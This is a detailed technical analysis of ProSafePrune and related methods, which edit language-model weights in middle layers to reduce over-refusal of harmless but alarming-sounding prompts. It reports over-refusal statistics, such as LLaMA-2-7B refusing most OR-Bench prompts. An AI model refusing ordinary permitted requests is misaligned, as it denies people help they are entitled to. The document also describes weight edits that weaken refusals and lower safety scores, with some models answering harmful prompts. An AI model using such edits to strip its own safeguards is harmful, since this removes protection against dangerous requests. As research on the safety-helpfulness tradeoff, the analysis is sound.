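The derivation has two gaps. First, it drops the terms that make the probabilities sum to one, assuming that they cancel. In general they cancel only if $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are equal, which would leave no difference for ProFS to detect. Second, the toxic component of $x_i^+$ also enters the step from the right, where it changes how $W$ responds to its input, whereas ProFS multiplies $W$ from the left and filters its output. The argument is therefore better understood as an analogy than as a proof that the two methods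 are equivalent.

Uppaal and colleagues also found some experimental support when they calculated the actual first DPO step for GPT-2. They measured how much of the step lay in the toxic subspace with the ratio $\lVert PG\rVert_F/\lVert G\rVert_F$, where $G$ is the gradient that determines the step. The ratio was well above that of a random matrix and increased with the number of training pairs, especially in later layers. However, a ratio of 0.4, near the top of the range they plot, means only 16 percent of the step's squared size lies in the subspace.

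The first step may also differ from the result of full training. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues) studied four models after DPO and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, some of which reduced toxicity while others promoted its opposite. This doesn't rule out a low-dimensional toxic subspace, because many neurons can contribute to one direction. But a projection can only remove a matrix's output along a direction, while training can also strengthen an alternative.

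## Choosing which layers to prune

ProSafePrune and ProFS edit only some of a model's layers, so their users have to choose which. In other work, LASER's best edits were mostly in late layers, and Shihab and colleagues picked layers by how steeply their singular values fall. Chen and colleagues look for layers whose outputs differ most clearly between harmless, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts, assuming that a layer that separates the three kinds well is also a good place to edit.

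### How well a layer separates the prompts

Chen and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987 for judging how well a set of points divides into groups. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

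A point's score is close to 1 if the point is much nearer to its own group than to the nearest other group, 0 if the two distances are equal, and negative if the point is nearer to the other group. A layer's score is the average over all points.

Suppose a layer's outputs are single numbers: 0 and 2 for safe prompts, 3 and 5 for pseudo-harmful ones, and 8 and 10 for harmful ones. The output 0 is 2 away from the other safe output and an average of 4 away from the pseudo-harmful ones, so it scores (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The output 2 is 2 away from the other safe output and an average of 2 away from the pseudo-harmful ones, so it scores 0. The six scores average only 0.36, even though cuts at 2.5 and 6.5 would separate the three groups perfectly.

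In LLaMA-2-7B, the scores peak in the middle layers at about 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. At that score, a typical output is only about 6 percent closer to outputs of its own kind than to those of the nearest other kind. The middle layers therefore separate the prompts better than the other layers do, but still weakly.

How weak this separation is depends on the number of dimensions. Take two groups whose points scatter with a standard deviation of one in each of $d$ independent directions, and whose centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. If $d$ is large, two points from the same group are typically $\sqrt{2d}$ apart and two points from different groups $\sqrt{2d+\delta^2}$, so

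$$s\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d+\delta^2}}.$$

With $d=100$, a score of 0.06 corresponds to $\delta\approx5.1$, and a boundary halfway between the centres would misclassify about 0.5 percent of the points. In two dimensions, groups with the same score would overlap heavily.

The difference matters because the selection rule comes from *Just Enough Shifts*, which calculates silhouette scores after reducing the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE. T-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Chen and colleagues also make t-SNE plots, but they define the score on the activation vectors and don't specify whether they reduce the vectors first.

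The score also doesn't show what separates the groups. Chen and colleagues took each kind of prompt for the edit from a different dataset. If they used the same prompts for the scores, a layer could score well because the datasets differ in topic or style. A layer could also score well if it separates safe prompts from the rest but mixes harmful and pseudo-harmful ones, which the edit has to treat differently.

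### From a ranking to a choice

Chen and colleagues use the silhouette scores only to shortlist layers. They take 5 to 10 layers around the highest-scoring one, depending on model size, and try pruning different layers within this window. They test each version on 50 pseudo-harmful and harmful prompts and keep the layers with the best tradeoff score. This step measures the effect of pruning directly, so it can correct a poor ranking, but only within the window.

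Fifty prompts is a small sample for comparing layer ranges. If half of them are harmful, a single changed response shifts either compliance or safety by 4 points, and the tradeoff score by 2. A ten-layer window contains 55 contiguous ranges, so the top-scoring one may rank first partly by luck. For LLaMA-2-70B, the search selected ten consecutive layers, the most that the largest window allows.

### Middle layers against both ends

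Chen and colleagues tested the choice of layers in LLaMA-2-7B by pruning the first four and the last four layers instead. The first two columns of scores show compliance and the last two show safety, in percent.

| Layers pruned | OR-Bench | PHTest | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| 0–3 (bottom) | 14.0 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| 13–16 (middle) | 73.0 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
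| 28–31 (top) | 13.0 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

On OR-Bench, only pruning the middle layers made a large difference, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these layers are critical for telling harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts apart. Their summary omits the PHTest result for the bottom layers, where pruning layers 0–3 eliminated 64 percent of the refusals, compared with 86 percent for the middle layers. It also reduced safety slightly less than pruning the middle layers did.

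One possible explanation is that many PHTest prompts, such as the one about killing a mosquito, contain a single alarming word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. If the early layers react mainly to such words, as the probes in the previous section suggested, weakening that reaction could be enough for these prompts but not for the hard prompts in OR-Bench, which may sound alarming as a whole. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

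Position in the stack probably explains the poor results at the two ends better than weaker edits do, since $\Omega$ retained roughly 8 to 11.5 percent of the squared size of the harmful directions in every layer. After an edit to layers 0–3, another 28 layers can still detect that the prompt sounds dangerous. By layer 28, earlier layers may already have written the tendency to refuse into the residual stream, and pruning the last four layers doesn't erase it.

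*Just Enough Shifts* found a similar pattern with ACTOR, which trains the model to move its activations at one layer along or against a refusal direction. Targeting layer 13 of LLaMA-2-7B raised average compliance over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 90.7 percent, while targeting layer 5 or layer 25 left it at 61.2 and 61.6 percent respectively. The method computes a new refusal direction for each target layer, so the failures at layers 5 and 25 could be due to a poor direction, a poor location, or both.

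Together, these tests are good evidence for pruning the middle layers of LLaMA-2-7B rather than the first or last ones. They don't show that layers 13–16 are the best choice, because the pruning ablation tested only 12 of the 32 layers.

Chen and colleagues also varied the layer in Qwen2.5-7B, where they prune only one:

| Layer pruned | None | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
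| OR-Bench compliance, percent | 83.5 | 96 | 93 | 91 | 91 | 96 |

The paper concludes that the choice of middle layer matters little. All five edits raised compliance, but the model still refused 4 percent of prompts after the most effective edit and 9 percent after the least effective. Layer 16, used in the main experiment, tied for the lowest compliance. It may have been the best compromise, since pruning layer 14 or 18 could have made the model answer more harmful prompts, but the paper reports no safety scores for this comparison.

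### How wide the middle is

The next table shows the layers Chen and colleagues chose for each model. Layer numbers start at 0, so layers 13–16 of a 32-layer model span 13/32 to 17/32 of its depth.

| Model | Layers in model | Layers pruned | Depth | Strength $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 13–16 | 41–53% | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 18–25 | 45–65% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80 | 20–29 | 25–38% | 1.0 |
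| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 19–22 | 59–72% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16 | 57–61% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 28 | 58–60% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 20–21 | 31–34% | 1.0 |

"Middle" here means anywhere from a quarter to almost three quarters of the way through the model. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B have the same number of layers, yet the ranges chosen for them don't overlap. Someone pruning a new model could infer from the table that the first and last quarters are poor candidates, but would still have to search the rest.

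The number of layers to prune also varies between models. Chen and colleagues report that pruning one layer worked well in the Qwen models but had a negligible effect in the LLaMA models, a difference they attribute to the LLaMA models' more severe over-refusal. They also found that pruning more layers made the Qwen models answer some harmful prompts.

The bell-curve model behind $d'$ in the previous section helps check this explanation. LLaMA-2-7B originally refused 89 percent of the OR-Bench prompts, which puts the centre of their danger scores 1.23 standard deviations above the refusal threshold. The edit moved the centre to 0.61 below the threshold, a shift of 1.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, the centre moved from 0.97 below the threshold to 1.34 below, a shift of 0.37. The LLaMA edit therefore moved the scores five times as far with four times as many layers, at the same $\lambda$. The two models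 responded about equally per layer, but LLaMA started with more refusals to remove.

On this account, a shift of 0.37 from a single layer would have raised LLaMA-2-7B's compliance from 11 to about 20 percent. Chen and colleagues give no figures for their single-layer trials, but an effect of that size would hardly be negligible. Pruning the layers together may therefore have a larger effect than the sum of pruning each alone, for instance because the others compensate when only one is pruned.

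With only one target layer, ACTOR raised LLaMA-2-7B's OR-Bench compliance from 29.5 to 76.3 percent, measured with its own prompts and judge. One layer may have been enough because training, unlike pruning, can also strengthen an alternative to refusing. The paper is inconsistent about which weights it trains. Its algorithm updates only layer 13, but another passage refers to updating the parameters before the target layer.

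### From "readable here" to "edit here"

The silhouette score measures how well we can read the kind of prompt from a layer's outputs. To conclude that this layer is the right one to edit, we need several further premises:

1. The layer's outputs differ between prompts that trigger the behaviour and prompts that don't.
2. Later layers use this difference to produce the behaviour.
3. The layer's own weights create or strengthen the difference, instead of only passing it on.
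4. Other layers don't make up for the loss when we remove it.
5. No other layer would be a better place for the edit.

A high silhouette score supports only the first.

Several studies have found information that probes can read from a model's activations but the model doesn't seem to use. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), probes picked up a grammatical distinction more accurately than the model's answers reflected it. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream didn't change the answers at any strength tested. Replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt did change them, but the effect depended on the layer and differed between base and instruction-tuned models.

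Probes may still help to narrow down the layers, though the evidence is mixed. In Whisper, a speech recognition model, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.004 between how well a probe could read a speaker's sex or gender from a layer and how much an intervention at that layer helped. The probe worked best at layer 9 and the intervention at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the probe worked best at layer 13 and the intervention at layer 12. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an intermediate result for Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe was informative throughout layers 0–15, but intervening had the largest effect at layer 5. A probe like this can identify a range of layers but not the best layer within it, which is a good reason for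 Chen and colleagues to add a direct search.

All of these interventions change activations while the model runs, so their failures may not carry over to changes in the weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which also separates what a probe can detect from what has a causal effect, explicitly limits its negative results to interventions on activations.

### Where the signal comes from

Because the residual stream carries information forward, a difference that is readable at layer 14 may have been there since layer 8. An experiment by Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, illustrates the problem. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, one preferred by human judges and one rejected. For each pair, the measure was how much more probable the model found the preferred response:

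$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

Chaudhury then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with those of the tuned model and ran the remaining base layers on the result. The replacement raised $\Delta\log p$ most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late ones. Chaudhury concludes that preference training is localised in the middle of the model.

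But this experiment transplants activations, not weights. The tuned activations at layer 8 contain everything the tuned model's layers have written to the residual stream up to that point. A peak at layer 8 therefore shows that the preference signal is present there in a form the later base layers can use. Earlier layers may have produced that signal, so the peak offers little guidance on which weights to prune.

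The supporting analyses are also weaker than they look. Chaudhury used a regression to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18), and it was negative, so larger distances went with smaller gains. In another test, four singular directions of the tuned activations at layer 9 reproduced the whole effect (161.6 against 160.3). The text gives their share of the variance as about 15 percent, but the accompanying table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the four directions contained nearly all the variance, and it is unsurprising that they reproduced the effect.

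In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared activations for pairs of prompts. They found that, from a certain layer onwards, the activations for a normal and a malicious prompt differ more than those for two normal prompts. Base models without safety training showed no such gap. To find the exact range in LLaMA-2-7B, they multiplied the weights in different ranges of layers by 1.15 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming prompts the model refused. The original model refused 169. Refusals rose to 237 when they scaled layers 9–14 and to 297 for layers 6–14, but were only 189 for layers 5–14. They concluded that layers 6–14 matter most for safety.

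This range shares only layers 13 and 14 with the layers Chen and colleagues prune. In LLaMA-3-8B, the two ranges don't overlap. Li and colleagues made that model refuse more malicious prompts by strengthening layers 7–12, while Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal by pruning layers 19–22.

The second result is more surprising in light of another test, in which Li and colleagues moved the second half of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B's layers into the base model. The combined model answered questions more sensibly but still didn't refuse malicious ones. Layers 19–22 belong to that half, so they can't produce refusals in the base model without tuned layers before them. Yet pruning them cut the tuned model's refusals on OR-Bench from 67 to 29 percent. Earlier layers may detect the apparent danger while later ones help turn it into a refusal, in which case editing either group could reduce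 refusals, even though the behaviour starts in the earlier one.

### Does localisation predict where edits work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which starts by adding random noise to the name of the subject. For a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied the original MLP outputs back into a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

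$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

A value near 1 means those layers carry enough information to recover the fact. Because this measure is causal, it is a stronger basis for choosing a layer than a silhouette score.

Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that adds a rank-one matrix to the down matrix of a single layer. Edits were generally no more successful at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should have been if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

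This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, including erasing a fact. Across all combinations of method and aim, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

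The result weakens the case for using the location of information to choose which layers to edit, but it doesn't directly refute the layer choice in ProSafePrune. Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing it, whereas Chen and colleagues use the same layers for all prompts. ROME also writes a new answer into the model, which can override the old one from many places, while removing something works only where the model depends on it. Even the erasure edits in the experiment could suppress a fact by writing something new.

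Some later work supports this distinction. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues' result but reports that disabling a few located attention heads removes specific capabilities. Evidence from other edits is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied language models that fill in masked words over several passes. Three ways of locating facts agreed with one another, but how well they predicted the best layers to edit depended on the model. For one model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much broader range of layers than the one where the facts appeared to be. The paper therefore chose its editing layers by testing edits directly.

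In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. They first used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best predicted truthfulness. Adding the average difference between the activations for true and false answers worked much better at these heads than at random sets of 16. But when they optimised the edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, and both came close to the results of training the output matrices of all heads. They then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were as effective on their own, none of which had high probe accuracy.

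Readable layers might also be good places to prune because ProSafePrune can find usable directions there. It computes its directions from the same kind of activations that determine the silhouette score. Where the three kinds of prompt are hard to separate, the estimated directions may be mostly noise, and an edit built from them will fail even if the layer is important. Wang and Veitch give this as a possible explanation for the poor results of simple edits at random heads. The failures at the two ends of LLaMA-2-7B may likewise be partly failures to find the right directions, in which case a different way of computing them might make other layers work as well.

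## Pruning one matrix against pruning every matrix in a layer

ProSafePrune edits all seven matrices in every layer it changes. To find out which of them matter, Chen and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B one submodule at a time, treating the three MLP matrices as a single submodule, and measured compliance on 200 OR-Bench prompts. They report only the compliance rates, from which the other two columns are calculated.

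| Pruned | Compliance, percent | Change in prompts answered | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | – | – |
| Q | 10.5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| K | 11.5 | +1 | +0.05 |
| V | 30.5 | +39 | +1.27 |
| O | 16.0 | +10 | +0.43 |
| MLP | 19.0 | +16 | +0.64 |
| *Sum of the five edits* | – | +65 | +2.34 |
| Everything | 73.0 | +124 | +3.09 |

The five separate gains add up to 32.5 percentage points, but pruning every matrix together gained 62. Chen and colleagues infer that over-refusal probably comes from interaction between the submodules rather than from any one of them.

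Two edits interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is in place. The edits almost certainly interacted on individual prompts. If the separate edits to K, V, O and the MLP turned no answers back into refusals, they got the model to answer at most 66 prompts between them, so at least 58 prompts needed more than one edit. But that could happen even if every edit lowered the model's tendency to refuse by a fixed amount, because a prompt far above the refusal threshold would need several edits to fall below it. The more interesting possibility is that pruning one matrix makes pruning another lower that tendency more.

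### Adding effects in log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for adding effects. A model that complies with 11 percent of prompts has most of them well above its refusal threshold, so a moderate edit moves few across. The same edit would move many more if half of the prompts were already below the threshold. The log-odds scale allows for this. For a compliance rate $p$ it is

$$\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

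which is zero at 50 percent and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The MLP edit's gain of 0.64 log-odds is worth 8 points to a model that starts at 11 percent, but about 16 points to one that moves from 42 to 58 percent.

If the edits simply add on this scale, the prediction for pruning everything is the baseline plus the five changes:

$$\hat\ell=\ell_0+\sum_m(\ell_m-\ell_0)=\ell_Q+\ell_K+\ell_V+\ell_O+\ell_{\text{MLP}}-4\ell_0\approx0.25.$$

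This corresponds to a compliance rate of about 56 percent. The bell-curve model used earlier for $d'$ gives a similar figure, 53 percent. Simply adding the gains predicts 43.5 percent, which is 29.5 points below the observed 73 percent. The change of scale accounts for about 13 of those points, so it explains part of the apparent surplus without any interaction between matrices.

The remaining gap is 0.75 log-odds, and sampling error could account for it. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ in log-odds. If we treat the six figures in the prediction as independent, the prediction has a standard error of about 1.0. The unedited model's log-odds enter the formula four times, so their variance counts sixteen times and makes up about 80 percent of the total variance. One standard error either side of the prediction covers 32 to 78 percent compliance, which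 includes the observed 73, so the table alone doesn't establish an interaction.

Assuming independence is cautious, though, because Chen and colleagues probably used the same 200 prompts throughout. An unusually difficult sample would then lower all the figures together, and part of the error would cancel. If each more effective edit unlocked every prompt that the less effective ones did, plus some others, the standard error of the gap would be only about 0.35, making the gap just over two standard errors. Results for individual prompts would show how close the experiment came to this case, but without them the table is compatible with either a real interaction or none.

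### A threshold or a larger edit

The simplest explanation for the whole pattern is that the model refuses when a prompt's danger score passes a threshold. Each matrix contributes to that score, and pruning a matrix removes part of its contribution, so the matrices need not affect one another. If this is right, the effects of any combination of edits on the log-odds of compliance should roughly add. Pruning V and the MLP together should give about 45 percent compliance, V and O about 40 percent, and O and the MLP about 27 percent.

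Pruning every matrix in a layer also changes about twelve times as many weights as pruning V alone, which could explain why it worked better. If so, pruning V harder, or in more layers, should work as well as pruning the whole layer. Size can't explain the differences between the separate edits, though. Pruning Q or K, which are each as large as V, had no effect, and pruning the MLP, which has eight times as many weights as V, achieved less than pruning V.

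Chen and colleagues tested different pruning strengths and found that pruning the same matrices more strongly has a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased OR-Bench compliance from 86 to 95.5 percent, a rise of 1.24 in log-odds, and lowered the JailbreakBench safety score from 92 to 85. The main experiment used $\lambda=0.6$ and reached 93 percent compliance, a log-odds rise of 0.77, or 62 percent of the rise at $\lambda=1$. This is close to the 60 percent we would expect if the edit shifted a danger score in proportion to its strength, though with only 200 prompts the close match is partly luck.

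The published measure of edit size is too coarse to compare the submodules. Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the share of a matrix's squared size that the edit removes, and this bound averages 6.7 percent for LLaMA-2-7B. They don't report how much each type of matrix loses. As the worked example showed, the same $\lambda$ can remove very different amounts from different matrices, so V may have performed better partly because its edit was stronger.

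### V and O in sequence

V and O act one after the other, which might seem a natural source of interaction. For a single attention head, ignoring the attention weights, content passes through the product $W_OW_V$. Pruning both matrices gives

$$W_O'W_V'=W_OW_V-\lambda\,\Omega_OW_OW_V-\lambda\,W_O\Omega_VW_V+\lambda^2\,\Omega_OW_O\Omega_VW_V.$$

The second term on the right is the effect of pruning O alone, and the third is the effect of pruning V alone. The last term appears only when we prune both, and it has the opposite sign. If both edits target the same signal, this term adds back the part that the other two both subtract. For example, if each edit alone halves the signal, both together leave a quarter of it, so they remove 75 percent rather than the 100 percent we would get by adding their separate effects.

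If all that matters is that V and O act in sequence, their effects should overlap, and compliance should be below 40 percent after pruning both. The last term can also add to the effect, because the two edits remove different directions and the signals they change may partly cancel. But the simplest form of this explanation makes the high joint score harder to explain.

Q and K can overlap even more completely, because the attention score is a dot product. If $P$ is a projector, removing its directions from both the query $q$ and the key $k$ gives

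$$\big[(I-P)q\big]^\top(I-P)k=q^\top(I-P)k.$$

Removing the directions from the key has no further effect once they have been removed from the query. This identity ignores the position-dependent rotation that LLaMA applies to queries and keys, and it assumes that both matrices lose the same directions, whereas ProSafePrune derives separate directions for each. Still, it shows that editing two interacting matrices need not be twice as effective as editing one.

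### When other components compensate

The joint edit could also do better because the model partly compensates for each separate edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output for other prompts. They then compared two measures of the sublayer's importance: its direct contribution to the score of the model's predicted word, and how far that score fell after the replacement.

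In most layers, removing a sublayer lowered the predicted word's score by less than the sublayer's direct contribution to it. The drop should have been at least as large as that contribution, and larger if later sublayers depended on the one removed. In the published examples, removing attention in layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more to the predicted word. Late MLPs, which normally lowered that word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70 percent of the drop. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

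A weak effect after removing a component therefore doesn't show that the component was unimportant. Suppose two components each add 1.0 to a refusal score, and each compensates for 70 percent of the loss when only the other is removed. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 2.0, over three times the sum of the separate effects. Much less compensation would explain the LLaMA-2-7B result. The effects of the separate edits add up to 2.34 log-odds, while the joint edit achieved 3.09. Compensation could account for this difference if it cancelled about a quarter of each separate effect and the joint edit prevented it.

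Self-repair predicts a surplus only if the matrices that compensate are among those pruned, as when the MLPs in layers 13–16 make up for changes to V in the same layers. The joint edit prunes layers 13–16 and leaves the 15 layers after them intact. If the compensation comes from those later layers, it weakens the joint edit too and doesn't explain why that edit did better.

More recent evidence makes such local compensation plausible. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, while contributions from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the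 first two thirds of the layers. MLPs opposed both the attention sublayer just before them and the MLP in the previous layer, which suggests that MLPs do most of the correcting.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer reacts to another by changing the size of a layer's contribution to the next layer's input. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing contribution. They caution that such inputs never occur in normal use, and that the effect of removal may come from a separate repair mechanism.

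They also estimated which directions the next layer corrects. If a change $\Delta$ to its input alters its output by about $\mu\Delta$, the residual stream afterwards differs by

$$\Delta+\mu\Delta=(1+\mu)\Delta.$$

In 50 cases where one layer opposed another in Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest directions of the first layer's contribution clustered around two values of $\mu$. Near −1, the next layer cancels the change, so pruning such a direction from one layer would have no lasting effect. Near 0.5, the next layer amplifies the change, so the lasting effect of pruning would be 1.5 times the immediate effect. The outcome of a small edit therefore depends on how the next layer responds to the removed direction, which can't be determined from the edited matrix alone.

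Neither group tested the kind of edit that ProSafePrune makes. McGrath and colleagues replaced whole sublayer outputs and studied factual recall, and they left open whether self-repair also restores individual features. Patrawala and colleagues didn't study refusal and don't list LLaMA-2 among their model families. Compensation is a reasonable explanation for part of the joint effect, but no published experiment has shown that it contributes.

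### The missing controls

Five groups of matrices give 32 possible pruning combinations, including the unedited model, and Chen and colleagues report seven of them. Testing pairs would be the most useful addition, because the explanations predict different results for them. If only a threshold is involved, pruning V and the MLP together should produce about 45 percent compliance. If the MLP compensates for changes to V, compliance should be higher. If V and O overlap, pruning both should produce less than 40 percent.

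Testing a pair of edits would also be more precise, because the baseline enters the comparison only once. With 200 prompts per figure and independent errors, the standard error would be about 0.36 log-odds for V and the MLP, compared with 1.0 for all five edits. The five-edit test would need about 1,500 prompts per figure to detect a gap of 0.75 log-odds at two standard errors, which is more than the hard subset of OR-Bench contains.

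The size of the change needs a separate control. One could prune V alone and increase the strength until the residual stream after layer 16 changed as much as it does under the joint edit. This might require a $\lambda$ above 1, which is outside the method's allowed range but mathematically possible, since $\lambda=1$ usually removes only part of the targeted component. If pruning V alone then produced 73 percent compliance, the size of the change would explain the joint edit's advantage.

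Such tests would also have to measure safety. The table of separate edits has no scores for harmful prompts, so it can't show whether pruning V alone, at 30.5 percent, is a better compromise than pruning the whole layer, at 73 percent. Pruning V harder might raise compliance by making the model less cautious about everything. A fair test would compare how many harmful requests the model still refuses after edits that reach the same compliance rate.

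### Why damage overlaps

Shihab and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they deleted the largest 1 percent of singular directions from different matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many points the model lost on five benchmarks: GSM8K, school science questions (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension (DROP), a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), and exam questions with written reasoning (MMLU-CoT).

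| Matrices edited | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | DROP | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and K | 25.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| V and O | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| *Sum of the three edits* | 57.0 | 43.8 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 36.9 |
| All of them | 32.4 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 25.1 |

On every benchmark, pruning all the matrices together lowered the score by less than the sum of the drops from pruning them separately. Once Q and K were pruned, pruning V and O as well lowered the GSM8K score by only another 4.5 points, and also pruning the MLP lowered it by 2.8 more.

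The losses also overlapped across layers. When Shihab and colleagues edited each of layers 16–24 alone, the GSM8K score fell by between 4.9 points (layer 17) and 21.2 points (layer 20). These losses add up to 99.5 points, far more than the model's original score of 57.8. Editing all nine layers together lowered the score by 34.3 points. That figure doesn't match any row of the component table, and it isn't clear which matrices the layer test covered, but the discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 34.3 and 99.5.

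Shihab and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the components may do partly redundant work, they may depend on a shared bottleneck later in the model, or the score may have too little room to fall. The last reason certainly contributes, since three separate losses totalling 57.0 points would leave an accuracy of 0.8 percent, but it doesn't fully explain the result. If the three losses added in log-odds, where there is no floor, accuracy would have fallen to about 12 percent, but it fell only to 25.4 percent. With 1,319 problems per figure, treated as independent, that gap is nearly six standard errors, so this overlap is much better established than the surplus in ProSafePrune.

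A likely reason is that the edits make the model fail many of the same problems. Applied separately, the three edits left the model with 57, 75 and 70 percent of its original accuracy. If each edit caused failures independently of the others, the model would keep 30 percent of its original accuracy after all three and solve about 17 percent of the problems. It actually solved 25.4 percent, which suggests that it fails some problems after almost any edit but can still solve others after several.

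When several matrices are pruned, the damage can overlap while the change in behaviour accumulates. The damage can overlap partly because a solution in several steps fails if any essential step fails. If damage to attention already makes the model pick the wrong number, later damage to the MLP doesn't cause another failure. The change in behaviour can accumulate if several matrices contribute to the same danger score. The model refuses as long as that score stays above a threshold, so removing one contribution may have no visible effect. Each further edit brings the score closer to the threshold, until many prompts can fall below it at once.

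Edits whose log-odds effects simply add can look cooperative or redundant in percentage points, depending also on the model's starting compliance. LLaMA-2-7B began at 11 percent, where percentage-point gains grow as edits are combined, so the edits look cooperative. If the same log-odds changes applied to Qwen2.5-7B, which began at 83.5 percent, pruning V, O and the MLP separately would add about 11, 5 and 7 points, or 23 in total. Pruning everything would add only about 15, so the edits would look redundant, because compliance can't exceed 100 percent.

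The two experiments also used different models and chose directions differently, so they don't isolate the effect of the task. Shihab and colleagues removed a large share of each matrix regardless of what it contributed. A closer comparison would measure compliance and GSM8K accuracy after each of ProSafePrune's separate edits, but Chen and colleagues report accuracy on general benchmarks only for the joint edit.

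### Why V matters more than Q and K

V's 11.5-point lead over the MLP in the ProSafePrune table is too large to be due to sampling chance. It equals 2.7 standard errors if the two figures are independent. The 3-point difference between O and the MLP could easily be chance. Pruning Q changed the total by one prompt, as did pruning K.

Q and K set the attention weights while V supplies the content, which suggests an explanation. Suppose a head gives equal weight to "kill" and to a later word in the same request. The strength of the danger signal is 1.0 at "kill" and 0.6 at the later word, which has picked up some of it in earlier layers. The head then passes on 0.8. If an edit to Q and K halves the weight on "kill", the other word gets the rest, and the head still passes on

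$$0.25\times1.0+0.75\times0.6=0.7.$$

If an edit to V halves the danger signal instead, the head passes on 0.4. Attention weights sum to one, so taking weight from one token gives it to another, which may carry much of the same content. An edit to V weakens the content whichever token it comes from.

Many changes to Q and K leave the attention weights unchanged. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, and points out that changing a query affects attention only if it changes the scores of different tokens by different amounts. The softmax cancels any amount added equally to all scores. This may be a particular problem for ProSafePrune because it derives its directions from outputs averaged over all tokens in a prompt, and these averages reflect what the tokens have in common more than what distinguishes them. If an edit to K removes the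 same vector from every key, each query's scores all change by the same amount and attention stays the same, apart from the effect of rotary position embeddings.

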